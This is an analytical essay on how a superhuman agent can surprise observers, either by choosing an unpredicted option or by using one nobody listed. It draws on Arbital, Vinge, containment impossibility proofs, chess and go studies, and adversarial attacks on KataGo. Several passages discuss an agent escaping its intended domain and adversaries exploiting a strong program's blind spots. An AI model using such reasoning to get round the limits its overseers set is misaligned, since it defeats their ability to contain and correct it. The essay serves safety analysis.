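# Unpredicted Choices and Unlisted Options: Two Ways a Superhuman Agent Can Surprise Us

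## The two kinds of surprise and where the distinction comes from

A more capable agent can surprise an observer in two ways. The observer may know all the agent's options and still guess wrong about which one it will choose, or the agent may do something the observer never considered. The difference matters in AI safety because many precautions begin with a list of what a system might do. A complete list can help people prepare even for choices they fail to predict, but if the list has gaps, nobody knows which preparations are missing.

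Both kinds of surprise happen in daily life. A taxi passenger knows the three bridges over the river and expects the driver to take the middle one, but the driver takes the northern one. This is a *strategy-level surprise*, because the passenger could list the options but did not predict the choice. A tenant who has locked himself out thinks the locksmith might pick the lock, drill out the cylinder or break a pane. Instead, she feeds a bent rod through the letterbox and pulls down the handle on the inside. This is an *option-level surprise*, because the tenant had not thought of that option. A traffic report might have improved the passenger's guess, but the tenant could have learned much more about locks, drills and glass and still not thought of the letterbox.

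### Agents, options and domains

In 2015 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that do what their makers intend), drew a related distinction on the website Arbital.

An *agent* is a system that models its world, prefers some states of that world to others, and picks actions by their expected consequences. A person is an agent in this sense, and so, roughly, is a chess program. In *Standard agent properties*, Yudkowsky adds two points that bear on surprise. A realistic agent cannot evaluate every possible action except in very simple cases, so it searches only some of them. And an agent that faces rewards and penalties may gain the rewards or avoid the penalties in ways that the designers of the scheme did not foresee.

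A *domain* is the part of the world, or the formal game, in which the agent acts and its results are judged. Yudkowsky's *Logical game* distinguishes two domains that people call "chess". In logical chess, the universe consists only of a board and two players, and the rules of the game are the laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe or drug the opponent, or rearrange the pieces while he looks away. The same distinction applies to tic-tac-toe, and Yudkowsky thinks that an indisputable example of a narrow domain (roughly, one small and closed enough for us to master) generally has to be imaginary, such as logical tic-tac-toe.

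An *outcome* is how things stand at the end. In logical chess it is a win, a loss or a draw, while a real game might also end in a scandal. An *option* is a course of action together with the causal route by which it would work. In logical chess that route always runs through the rules, so an option is just a legal move. In a real game, the same move can be more than one option. A player may offer a bishop because taking it loses by force, or because this particular opponent grabs material when he is short of time. These are two options, and an observer might have thought of only one. A list of everything a system can output therefore may not be a list of its options. Anyone could in principle enumerate the messages that fit on a page, but it is much harder to list what those messages might lead their readers to do.

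A *strategy* is a plan for which option to take in each situation that may arise. In logical tic-tac-toe, people can manage both options and strategies. The first player has nine squares to choose from, the second has eight, and so on, and many games end early, so there are fewer than 362,880 orders of play. A patient child can learn a strategy that never loses. In chess, people can still list the options at each turn, but they can't survey the strategies. White has twenty legal first moves, sixteen with pawns and four with knights, and a beginner with a rule book could list the legal moves at any later turn too. But a strategy needs a move for every position that might come up, and after one move by each side there are already 400 of those.

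### A novice against a chess program

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. His example is a human novice playing one of the strongest modern chess programs. The program is uncontainable on the board because the novice cannot imagine everything it might do there. The novice can still easily contain it in the larger world, knowing that it will not reach out and upset the board.

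An agent is therefore uncontainable only relative to a particular observer and domain. If a second program of equal strength replaced the novice, it could presumably follow far more of what the first might do. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* accordingly lists cognitive uncontainability among the properties whose threshold depends on human ability, unlike choosing actions for their expected consequences, which it lists among the properties an agent has or lacks regardless of what humans can do.

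In Yudkowsky's account, greater intelligence is the classic source of uncontainability, but it is not the only one, and in a small enough domain it does not produce any. A perfect tic-tac-toe player may be cleverer than its human opponent, but it can only draw against anyone who knows the basic strategies, because the human can play perfectly too. Conversely, an AI system might be less competent than a person overall and still be hard to predict, if it searches a part of the space of possibilities that people handle badly. Yudkowsky suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this second pattern.

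In the chess example, the novice's confidence about the board comes from knowing that the program searches over legal moves and returns one. If the same program had a robot arm and a reason to use it, the novice would have to reconsider, even though the program would be no better at chess. Yudkowsky attaches a similar condition to tic-tac-toe. The perfect player stays containable only so long as it cannot, say, turn some of its transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The scenario is fanciful, but it illustrates his point that every game runs on a physical computer in a world far more complicated than the game. An observer who feels sure of having the whole list of options is therefore also assuming that the agent is confined to the domain the list describes.

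### From an unwritable story to Arbital

The older source of these ideas is a remark by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with the passage. Vinge recalls that he never wrote the "important" story, a sequel about the first amplified human, a person with artificially heightened intelligence. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that every writer who tries to create an intelligence greater than their own faces this problem. He expected people to face it in history too, at a point where extrapolation fails and they need new models.

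Vinge's remark that nobody can write the story covers two difficulties without separating them. The author might know all the hero's options but be unable to work out which one someone that clever would choose, or the hero might use means the author has never heard of. The first difficulty is close to what Arbital calls Vinge's Principle, that anyone who could predict exactly what a smarter agent would do must already be that smart. Arbital also rejects the most pessimistic reading of Vinge, that we can know nothing about minds greater than ours.

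Yudkowsky's page on cognitive uncontainability was created on 1 July 2015 and updated on 16 December 2015. It also defines the strong form, so both ideas existed by the end of that year. Arbital's index *By Editor* lists the strong form as a separate entry and credits both entries to Yudkowsky, but gives no dates.

Arbital's founders intended it as a successor to Wikipedia, and it gathered a good deal of writing on mathematics and AI alignment before the project ended in 2017. The site then deteriorated until nobody could create an account or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* describes how the team behind LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, eventually moved the public pages there. The team worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. A companion post on Yudkowsky's "lost"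 alignment articles is dated 20 February 2025.

According to the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words of Arbital. It recommends twenty pages to start with, including *Advanced agent properties* but not the page on either form of cognitive uncontainability. Many readers today therefore probably first meet the two terms as short entries in *Advanced agent properties*.

### Why "weak" and "strong" do not match choice and list

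Yudkowsky defines "cognitive uncontainability" and a "strong" form of it. His definitions do not include a "weak" form, and the index has no entry for one. "Weak cognitive uncontainability" is a later label for the plain term. It is useful for distinguishing the plain term from the strong form, but it should not be credited to him.

In the strong form, as Yudkowsky defines it, the agent knows facts that we do not and can use them to form strategies that we would not recognise in advance as successful. For example, a medieval householder shown a sketch of an air conditioner would not recognise that the device would work.

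The weak form already includes missing options as well as unpredicted choices, so the weak and strong forms don't correspond to the two kinds of surprise. Arbital explains the weak form by saying that the AI "can do things we didn't think of". The locked-out tenant shows that an option can be missing even when nobody lacks knowledge of the world. He knew about letterboxes and door handles, so although he hadn't thought of the trick, he needed no new facts to understand it once he saw the rod. A chess player who has never considered that an opponent might bribe the referee is in the same position.

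The plain form of uncontainability also includes unpredicted choices. Yudkowsky treats the unpredictability of a smarter agent's moves as one way uncontainability arises, so his novice counts as unable to contain the program on the board despite being able to list every legal move.

Go provides a real case that blurs the pairing from the other side. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its moves astonished him. War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, reports that AlphaGo put the odds of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. Yet any player could have listed it, since it was a legal move on a board with 361 points. According to a commentary published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, professionals who analysed the first two games thought that play had favoured Lee before shifting to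 AlphaGo. The commentary suggests that they had misread the board because human players did not understand what AlphaGo's moves meant, and that Lee's chances had been slipping all along.

That was a conjecture made around the time of the match. If it is right, experts looked at options on their own list and could not see why those options were good. They knew all the rules of go but lacked the calculation, so the case resembles the strong form without being an example of it. An observer's failure to recognise a good option is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that the option was missing from the list.

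Yudkowsky's strong form depends on what an observer would have to learn before a solution made sense. The distinction between unpredicted choices and unlisted options depends on which options the observer had already thought of, and it is the one that matters to someone who has to prepare. But observers can't easily apply it to their own lists. The tenant could not have found the missing option by rereading his three items, because nothing in them showed that an option was missing. Any warning has to come from outside the list, most obviously from the domain. An ordinary front door allows for overlooked options such as the letterbox, whereas logical tic-tac-toe does not. Which features of a domain predict that our list will be missing options?

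## Knowing the options but not the choice

In logical chess and logical go, the rules define every option, so a stronger program can surprise us only by which one it chooses. This makes the two games useful for studying how much it matters that we can't predict the choice, and how much an observer can do despite that.

### Vinge's Principle

The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If a club player could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, she could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the moves she predicted. She doesn't play that well, so there must be positions in which she can't predict its move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same reasoning to the programmers of a superhuman chess program. By building something that plays better than they do, they give up the ability to predict its exact moves.

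The argument rules out only a forecaster who is nearly always right. A player who could foresee nine of Deep Blue's moves in ten might still lose every game to it, since the tenth could decide the game. Vinge's Principle is therefore compatible with a great deal of successful prediction, and we can find out how much only from evidence.

The principle applies only where perfect play is out of reach, which excludes logical tic-tac-toe, and only to a forecaster working without machine aid. A reader who commented on the Arbital entry asked whether we could predict Deep Blue's moves by running all its computations by hand on paper, while conceding that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. We could in principle, but a person who did so could also *play* as well as Deep Blue, given absurdly long to think about each move, so the link between predicting and playing still holds.

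Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, models a human who can read and copy the AI's source code and so take its strategy as given, while the AI has no such access to the human's brain. He proves that if the human always picks the best reply, no AI can be superhuman in his sense, which requires that the human never outperform it in any game. His counterexample is a long "centipede" game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue and the total payoff grows as long as they continue. An AI that stops at once does worse than ordinary people, who mostly continue. If the AI is likely enough to continue, a human who knows its strategy can choose the best reply and outperform it.

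The result depends on the human getting the AI's strategy in a usable form. Someone with Deep Blue's source code would still have to run it to find out its moves. People who face a stronger agent usually don't have access to its strategy, and Ismail notes that without access the human would be responding to a belief about the strategy, which might be wrong.

### Why an unexpected move can be bad news

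A spectator watching Deep Blue play an amateur can't predict its next move but has little doubt that it will win. Yudkowsky calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, which means being less sure of a smarter agent's next action but more sure of the outcome. This sounds paradoxical, since the moves produce the outcome. He explains it with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue.

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the spectator gives each a probability of 5%. Exactly one of the 20 moves will occur, so the things she calls 5% likely happen 5% of the time, which means her forecast is well calibrated. But it uses no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. Any move Deep Blue makes will have log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of surprise, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss.

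RandomBlue picks each move at random from the forecast the spectator would have made for Deep Blue in that position, so her expectations about the next move are the same for both players. But she would expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well expect to beat RandomBlue. Her beliefs about how the game will end therefore include something that her beliefs about each move do not. Arbital attributes this to her lack of *logical omniscience*, meaning that she doesn't have the computing power to work out everything that follows from her beliefs about each position.

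A flat forecast makes every move equally unexpected, so we need a forecast that uses some knowledge of chess to see the difference between the two players. Suppose Deep Blue could leave its queen where a pawn can capture it, and the spectator thinks there is a 2% chance that this is a sound sacrifice. She also thinks Deep Blue would play the move 90% of the time if it were sound and 0.1% of the time if it were not. Her forecast for the move is then 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 1.9%.

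If Deep Blue then gives up the queen, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the sacrifice is sound from 2% to 0.018 / 0.019, or about 95%, so its opponent is probably losing. RandomBlue would also give up its queen 1.9% of the time, but it would do so whether or not the sacrifice worked. The probability therefore stays at 2%, and its opponent can take the queen and expect to win quickly. Both moves carry the same 5.7 bits of surprise, but only Deep Blue's is evidence that the sacrifice is sound.

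Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion from how Deep Blue selects a move. It plays the one with the highest estimated chance of winning. If it plays a move we didn't expect, it is more likely that we greatly underrated that move than that we overrated the one we expected, because the move it played had to beat all the others, including many we rated more highly.

### What a complete list still buys

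An observer who can't predict an agent's choice can still use the list of options to work out the largest possible loss. Suppose a supplier in a contract dispute can take exactly one of four actions, which would cost the customer 2, 3, 5 and 8 units. The supplier has much better lawyers, and the customer has no idea which action they will recommend. The customer can still lose at most 8 units, so setting aside that amount is enough to pay for any of the four.

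If the four courses were equally likely, the expected loss would be 4.5 units. A customer who knew that the supplier would take the course with the smallest loss could free 6 of the 8 units for other uses, but one who isn't sure of the forecast still needs all 8. Preparation can lower that figure without a forecast. If the customer pays for a measure that cuts the 8-unit loss to 4, then regardless of the lawyers' skill, the worst case falls to 5.

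This assumes that the loss listed for each option is correct, which is a stronger assumption than that the list is complete. The spectator had the queen sacrifice on her list but mistook it for a gift. When the damage comes twenty moves later, the loss listed for an option has to cover the worst that could follow from it. This is easy in a game, since nobody can lose more than the game and whatever they staked on it. Outside games, the loss listed for each option would need its own argument. If the supplier has a fifth option, the figure of 8 is no longer guaranteed.

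### Two impossibility proofs

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a proof by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which it defines as a system smarter than any person. Suppose a person could predict those decisions. That person could then make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

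This is Vinge's Principle with a superintelligence in place of Deep Blue, and it has the same limits. It rules out perfect prediction, but Yampolskiy accepts that it does not rule out better-than-random statistical prediction. He also thinks we can predict some features of advanced systems, such as the intermediate goals that agents with very different final aims would share.

His proof doesn't support his further conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. A program that can only print a legal chess move is unpredictable in his sense, but the worst it can do to its opponent is win the game. Unpredictable choices are dangerous only if some of the options are dangerous. If people know those options and have correctly judged how much harm each would do, they can prepare for all of them without knowing which one the agent will choose.

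Yampolskiy treats unpredictability as the same thing as cognitive uncontainability. He even quotes Arbital on the strong form, in which the agent uses facts that we lack, but no step of his proof depends on such facts. The proof works equally well for an observer who has listed every option and for one who has thought of three out of a hundred. His examples are just as mixed. Anyone could list the legal moves of Deep Blue or AlphaZero, but nobody would try to list every answer that IBM's Watson might have given on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

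*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) shows that no general procedure can tell whether running a program would harm humans. The proof relies on the undecidability of the *halting problem*, which means that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The paper describes a composite program that first runs a harmless program and then runs a routine that harms people. The composite does harm if and only if the first program stops. A perfect harm-checker would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

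The proof concerns a checker that gives the right answer for *every* program, and many particular programs are easier to check. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", simple computing machines that write as many symbols before stopping as any machine of their size can. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, but by 2016 mathematicians had found them for machines with up to four working states.

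Engineers likewise verify restricted kinds of programs in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions are no use for a superintelligence, because we would want it to tackle problems like epidemics and climate change with the state of the world as its input. They may be right about what people will want to build, but their theorem does not support that claim. Their definition of control is also demanding, because it requires a strategy that stops every harmful run and allows all the others. A checker that stopped every harmful run but also blocked many harmless programs would keep everyone safe and still not meet this definition.

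In this construction, the harmful act is a single named routine. The observer knows which option is dangerous but can't decide whether the program will reach it. So this theorem, too, holds even when the observer has a complete list of options. Neither proof distinguishes an unpredicted choice from a missing option or shows whether a list is worth making.

### How often people find the engine's move

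People can't predict a chess engine's moves perfectly, but the share of positions in which they play its first choice is a rough guide to how well they could predict them. A player who thought the engine would choose a better move than hers would normally play that move instead.

Amateurs choose the same move as a strong chess engine far more often than chance would predict. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared human moves with those of several engines and found the closest agreement, 46%, with a strong version of the neural-network engine Leela. A random guess among 20 legal moves would match the engine's move 5% of the time. Another strong version of Leela agreed with human players 40% of the time, whether their ratings were 1100, 1500 or 1900. (On this scale, regular club players fall between about 1200 and 1800 and the world's best are near 2800.) Oddly, the better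 amateurs did not agree with the engine more often. Perhaps much of the agreement comes from positions where the right move is obvious to everyone.

Work on much stronger players fits that guess. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, collected 10,317 games from tournaments played between 2010 and 2012. Of the moves they analysed, 108,663 came from players rated 2700 or higher, when fewer than 50 people in the world were rated above that level. Their model estimates how often a player of a given strength will choose the engine's top-ranked move in a given set of positions. The estimate rises in *forcing* positions, where only one move keeps an advantage or prevents a quick defeat.

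In *Chess Research and Public Interests*, Regan (2026) states the underlying principle that a strong player is more likely to find the best move when the gap in value between it and any other move is wider. He came to the subject after Silvio Danailov accused Vladimir Kramnik of using a chess program at the 2006 world championship. Regan tried to reproduce the accusation by checking how often Kramnik's moves matched the engine's, and found that "the engine's move" is hard to define because the move an engine ranks first can change as it searches deeper.

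For the 2014 data, Regan and colleagues ran the engines at settings that made them roughly as strong as the top human players, so agreement with these engines is weak evidence about agreement with something far stronger. They also found that positions in human games offer fewer reasonable moves than positions in games between computers. If so, engines playing each other may tend to reach the positions where their choices are hardest to guess.

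Top players have since memorised many engine moves. According to *Game Intelligence* (2023), an analysis of more than a billion chess moves, all elite players prepare with engines, so the engines' top moves are commonly known and often lead to draws. A grandmaster may know what the engine would play and choose something else in the hope of winning, so a mismatch between the two moves is harder to interpret than it used to be. Knowing the engine's move in this way doesn't contradict Vinge's Principle, because players who memorise engine moves at home have had help from a machine.

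### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's choices

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess positions where strong players were likely to miss AlphaZero's choice, then tried to teach it to them. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy.

They first searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, and called these patterns concepts. To make sure the positions were hard, they used only those where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

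Four grandmasters took part, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and three between 2700 and 2800. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles built on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in all |
|---|---|---|---|
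| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

The "before" scores show how badly some of the world's best players can do at matching a superhuman program when the positions were chosen to be difficult. The improvement is encouraging but rests on very little data. Each phase had only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the fourth player improved by a single puzzle. No comparison group attempted both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines, and the second set may have been easier.

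The players' comments are more informative than the scores. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could drive it away, because advancing the pawn would weaken the opponent's defences. A grandmaster had instead moved the bishop directly to the square AlphaZero planned to retreat to. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever and explained why it worked. In the final phase, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

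### Move 37 and professional go since

AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol astonished him, and Schut and colleagues note that it also surprised the commentators. Someone who knew nothing about go and spread their forecast evenly over the board would have given the move a probability of 1 in 361, or about 8.5 bits of surprise. AlphaGo put the odds of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. A forecaster who used those odds would have given the move a probability 28 times lower, or 13.3 bits of surprise. But the odds were for a human player, and nobody seems to have recorded a forecast of what AlphaGo would do.

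Professionals now train with go engines, and their play has changed. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured what they call strategic tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used the engine KataGo to estimate who would end up controlling each point on the board, then repeatedly added a random stone and recorded how the estimates shifted. Groups of stones and contested areas that shifted together received a strong link, especially if they were close to each other. The tension of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links, which is high when one move can upset several parts of the board at once.

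Since 2016, professional go players have kept tension higher than their predecessors did, and closer to the level of a strong engine. AlphaGo can't explain the whole rise, because tension was fairly stable until 2007 and began to climb after 2008, when earlier go programs were improving. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled above its earlier level.

Tension describes the kind of position that players accept, so a player could copy an engine's style without being able to predict its next move. The rest of the evidence is mixed too. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier studies that link exposure to AI with better and more original moves, but also with convergence on fewer patterns. In their own data, human error rates in balanced games still rise steadily through the late middlegame, while the error rates of the engines they compared seem to stay low. The legal moves have not changed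 since 2016, but people seem to have learned part of what astonished them then.

### When the weaker player surprises the stronger

A less capable player can surprise a more capable one. Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple heuristic, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the agent and whoever is trying to predict it. RandomBlue already fits this heuristic poorly, and there has since been a real counterexample in go.

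Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available go program. Each adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. While searching ahead, it could query KataGo's neural network to see how KataGo might reply. On the board, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

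Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching before each move. The researchers blocked the trick with a hard-coded rule and trained a second adversary against the patched program. This "cyclic" adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version, even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. Human amateurs could still beat the cyclic adversary, whose training had used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

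KataGo's search could reach the capturing move like any other legal move, but its evaluation was wrong. For most of a typical game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture. More search helped but didn't solve the problem. Even when KataGo used ten million search steps per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

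The adversary is not a clear counterexample to Vinge's Principle, even though it was the weaker player and predicted KataGo well enough to beat it. It had the help of KataGo's own network, and its predictions were far from perfect, since it modelled KataGo as playing without looking ahead. One of the researchers, a go expert, then learned the method from the game records and, without help from a program, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert could not have foreseen the bot's exact moves, but only needed to know one reliable fact about how it handles rings of stones.

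These games also show a weakness in Vingean uncertainty. A spectator who knew that KataGo outplays professionals, and that its opponent loses to amateurs, would have confidently predicted that KataGo would win, and would nearly always have been wrong. It makes sense to be confident that a strong agent will succeed only if its past opponents resemble the present one. Players had been using KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before them.

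The KataGo team began training KataGo against the attack in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its practice games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against one updated version. After further training, the adversary was winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences: KataGo's continued training on such positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. None withstood newly trained adversaries. The table gives some of the results for KataGo's own training and for the nine rounds. "Visits" are the search steps KataGo makes before each move, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

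| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits | Adversary's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, more of the same training | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| December 2023, more of the same training | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
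| May 2024, more of the same training | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Final-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |

The version with a different type of network also lost to cyclic attacks. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. Most of the other successful attacks were variations on the ring. People handle these variations easily, and an experienced player can teach a novice to defend against them. KataGo's training did not carry over reliably from one variation to the next.

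As in chess, the defenders could list the moves but not the strategies. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, and each patch dealt only with strategies that someone had already found. But under the rules of Go, a strategy the defenders had missed could do no more damage than make KataGo lose the game.

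## Not being able to list the options

The rules of go determine both which moves a player can make and how each move changes the board. In most other settings, we can know everything a system is able to output and still not know what those outputs would lead to. Suppose a language model, a program that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, can do nothing except send one message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. It has 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹, possible messages. That is far more than anyone could ever print, but the list is finite, and a short program could generate it given enough time. The list would include every message the model could send, but not what would happen if the model sent it.

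The list contains the messages the model might write but not what each would cause. One message asks a warehouse manager to move the three o'clock delivery to the back gate. This delays the delivery if nobody is waiting there, but begins a theft if an accomplice is waiting with a van. An option includes the causal route by which it works, so this message belongs to at least two options, and a reader can't identify either from the text alone.

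Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay he last updated in May 2025. The consequences of such a system's outputs depend on how they play out in the real world, which people don't fully know. He concludes that people cannot inspect an output to determine whether its consequences will be good.

People can often check an output for one particular consequence. Someone who asks for the two factors of a very large number could never have found them herself, but she can multiply them to check that the answer is right. But she can't tell from the multiplication whether the answer has other consequences, such as exposing the messages of a bank that relies on that number for encryption.

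### Potential actions and useful actions

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a standard model of repeated choice, in which each action moves the decision-maker from one state to another with some probability and earns a reward. The usual version assumes the decision-maker knows every available action. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) drop that assumption in *MDPs with Unawareness* and distinguish a large space of potential actions from the typically small set of useful ones.

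In a video game, the potential actions might be every combination of mouse movements, key presses and eye movements in front of a webcam. The useful ones are those that noticeably affect the game. A first-time player may think only of the arrow keys and not know that moving her eyes does anything. Similarly, people can in principle describe every proof technique in English, so the potential actions of a mathematician trying to prove a theorem are a subset of all English texts. But the mathematician doesn't think of herself as searching through texts, and a list of all of them wouldn't help her find the proof, even though it would be on the list.

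A person may know how valuable an option is without knowing what it involves. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a proof that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. A computer scientist can be sure that such a proof would be very valuable and still have no idea how it would go. Usually people know less. Someone who has found five useful actions may not be able to tell whether there is a sixth.

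Even the people who build a machine may be unable to list everything it can do. Most humanoid robots have more than 20 degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways their joints can move. Designers can program a few actions by hand, such as walking on a level floor, but Halpern and colleagues consider this practically impossible for something like walking over uneven rocks. They suggest thinking of the designers as unaware of some actions their own robot could perform.

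In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) count a robot's potential actions by dividing time into short slices, allowing a fixed number of basic movements in each slice, and treating every sequence of movements as an action. A robotic car that has ten steering positions and can change position once a second has 111,110 possible actions lasting up to five seconds. If it can change position every half-second, it has about 11 billion.

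Rong and colleagues call an action potentially useful if it changes the robot's situation without destroying the robot or leaving it out of control. Few actions meet even this low standard. For instance, most of what a robotic helicopter could do with its controls would crash it. They say a robot is aware of an action only if it identifies the action as potentially useful, because someone programmed the action in or the robot has simulated it. A humanoid that can walk but has never tried or simulated running is therefore unaware of running, even if its joints can make every movement that running requires.

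The same standard works for people watching a machine. An option is on their list once they connect the output with something it could achieve, and the output's appearance in an enumeration is not enough. Halpern and colleagues also prove theorems about when a learner can discover the useful actions it is missing, but the learner must know that it might be missing some.

### Four grades of failure

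An observer who failed to foresee what an agent did may have needed anything from a better forecast to several more centuries of progress in physics. The table lists four such failures, ordered by how much it would have taken to prevent them.

| Grade of failure | Example | What the observer would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredicted choice | A passenger knows all three bridges but not which one the taxi will take | A better forecast |
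| Overlooked option | A locked-out tenant doesn't think of the letterbox | To see the option once |
| Unrecognised option | A tenth-century householder sees the plans of an air conditioner | To see the option and learn new facts |
| Inexplicable option | A chimpanzee sees a helicopter | No explanation would be enough |

People commonly overlook options, both their own and other people's. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) imagines a traveller at San Francisco airport who phones the decision theorist Howard Raiffa to ask whether he should rent an Alfa Romeo. Raiffa asks for all the available courses of action. The traveller says he has no time to list them, so Raiffa tells him to stick to the important ones, and the traveller asks how important they must be. One answer is to model the expected loss from leaving out each consideration. The paper instead defends starting with whatever comes to mind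 and refining the model later. The first answer does seem circular, since nobody can estimate the loss from leaving out a consideration without first thinking of it. But people who start with whatever comes to mind will sometimes miss options they would have thought of with a few more minutes.

Yudkowsky's plain cognitive uncontainability covers all four grades on this scale, and his strong form begins with unrecognised options. The plain form therefore includes both unpredicted choices, such as the taxi, and missing options, such as the letterbox.

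The distinction can also divide cases within the strong form, because people sometimes think of an option and then rule it out because they lack a fact. Suppose a woman who wants to hide her whereabouts posts a photograph of plain blue sky. She wonders whether anyone could work out the country from it and decides that nobody could. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* describes a video in which Trevor Rainbolt correctly guesses that such a photograph was taken in Indonesia. An eight-minute video of successes doesn't show how often guesses like this fail. But if he can do it reliably, the option was on her list, and she dismissed it because she didn't know that a photograph of the sky can reveal the country.

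It is less clear whether any options are inexplicable to people. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) attributes an argument from chimpanzees to the more speculative writers on superintelligence. A chimpanzee up a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters, all of which obey the laws of physics. On this argument, a superintelligence could surprise people without breaking those laws, because people may know too little about what the laws allow.

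Nobody could teach the chimpanzee how a helicopter flies, whereas a few years of schooling would presumably let the medieval householder understand an air conditioner. Ten centuries of technical progress are therefore good evidence for unrecognised options but no evidence for inexplicable ones, since people at both ends of that period had much the same brains. Yudkowsky asks whether a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them, but leaves the question open. He sets aside the trivial sense in which people could follow rules on paper to simulate a mind that did understand. A person could carry out every step of such a simulation without understanding what that mind understood.

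### The air conditioner

The standard example of an unrecognised option is an air conditioner shown to someone from the tenth century. People then understood the problem of a hot house and could suggest sensible solutions, such as building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. But if one of them were given a blueprint of a modern air conditioner, correct in every detail, he wouldn't expect the machine to cool his house.

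The machine has to carry heat from inside the house to outside, where it is already hotter. Stuff's *Refrigerators* compares the same task in a refrigerator to wheeling manure out of a stable, except that nobody can see the heat or open the door to fetch it. A fluid called a refrigerant carries the heat through a closed loop of pipe.

1. Indoors, the liquid refrigerant flows through a coil at low pressure, where it boils at a temperature of, say, 5°C. Boiling absorbs heat, so the air that a fan blows over the coil comes out cold.
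2. An electric motor drives a compressor, which squeezes the vapour and makes it much hotter.
3. Outdoors, at the higher pressure, the vapour condenses at perhaps 50°C. That is hotter than the air on a summer's day, so the heat flows out of the pipe and the refrigerant turns back into a liquid.
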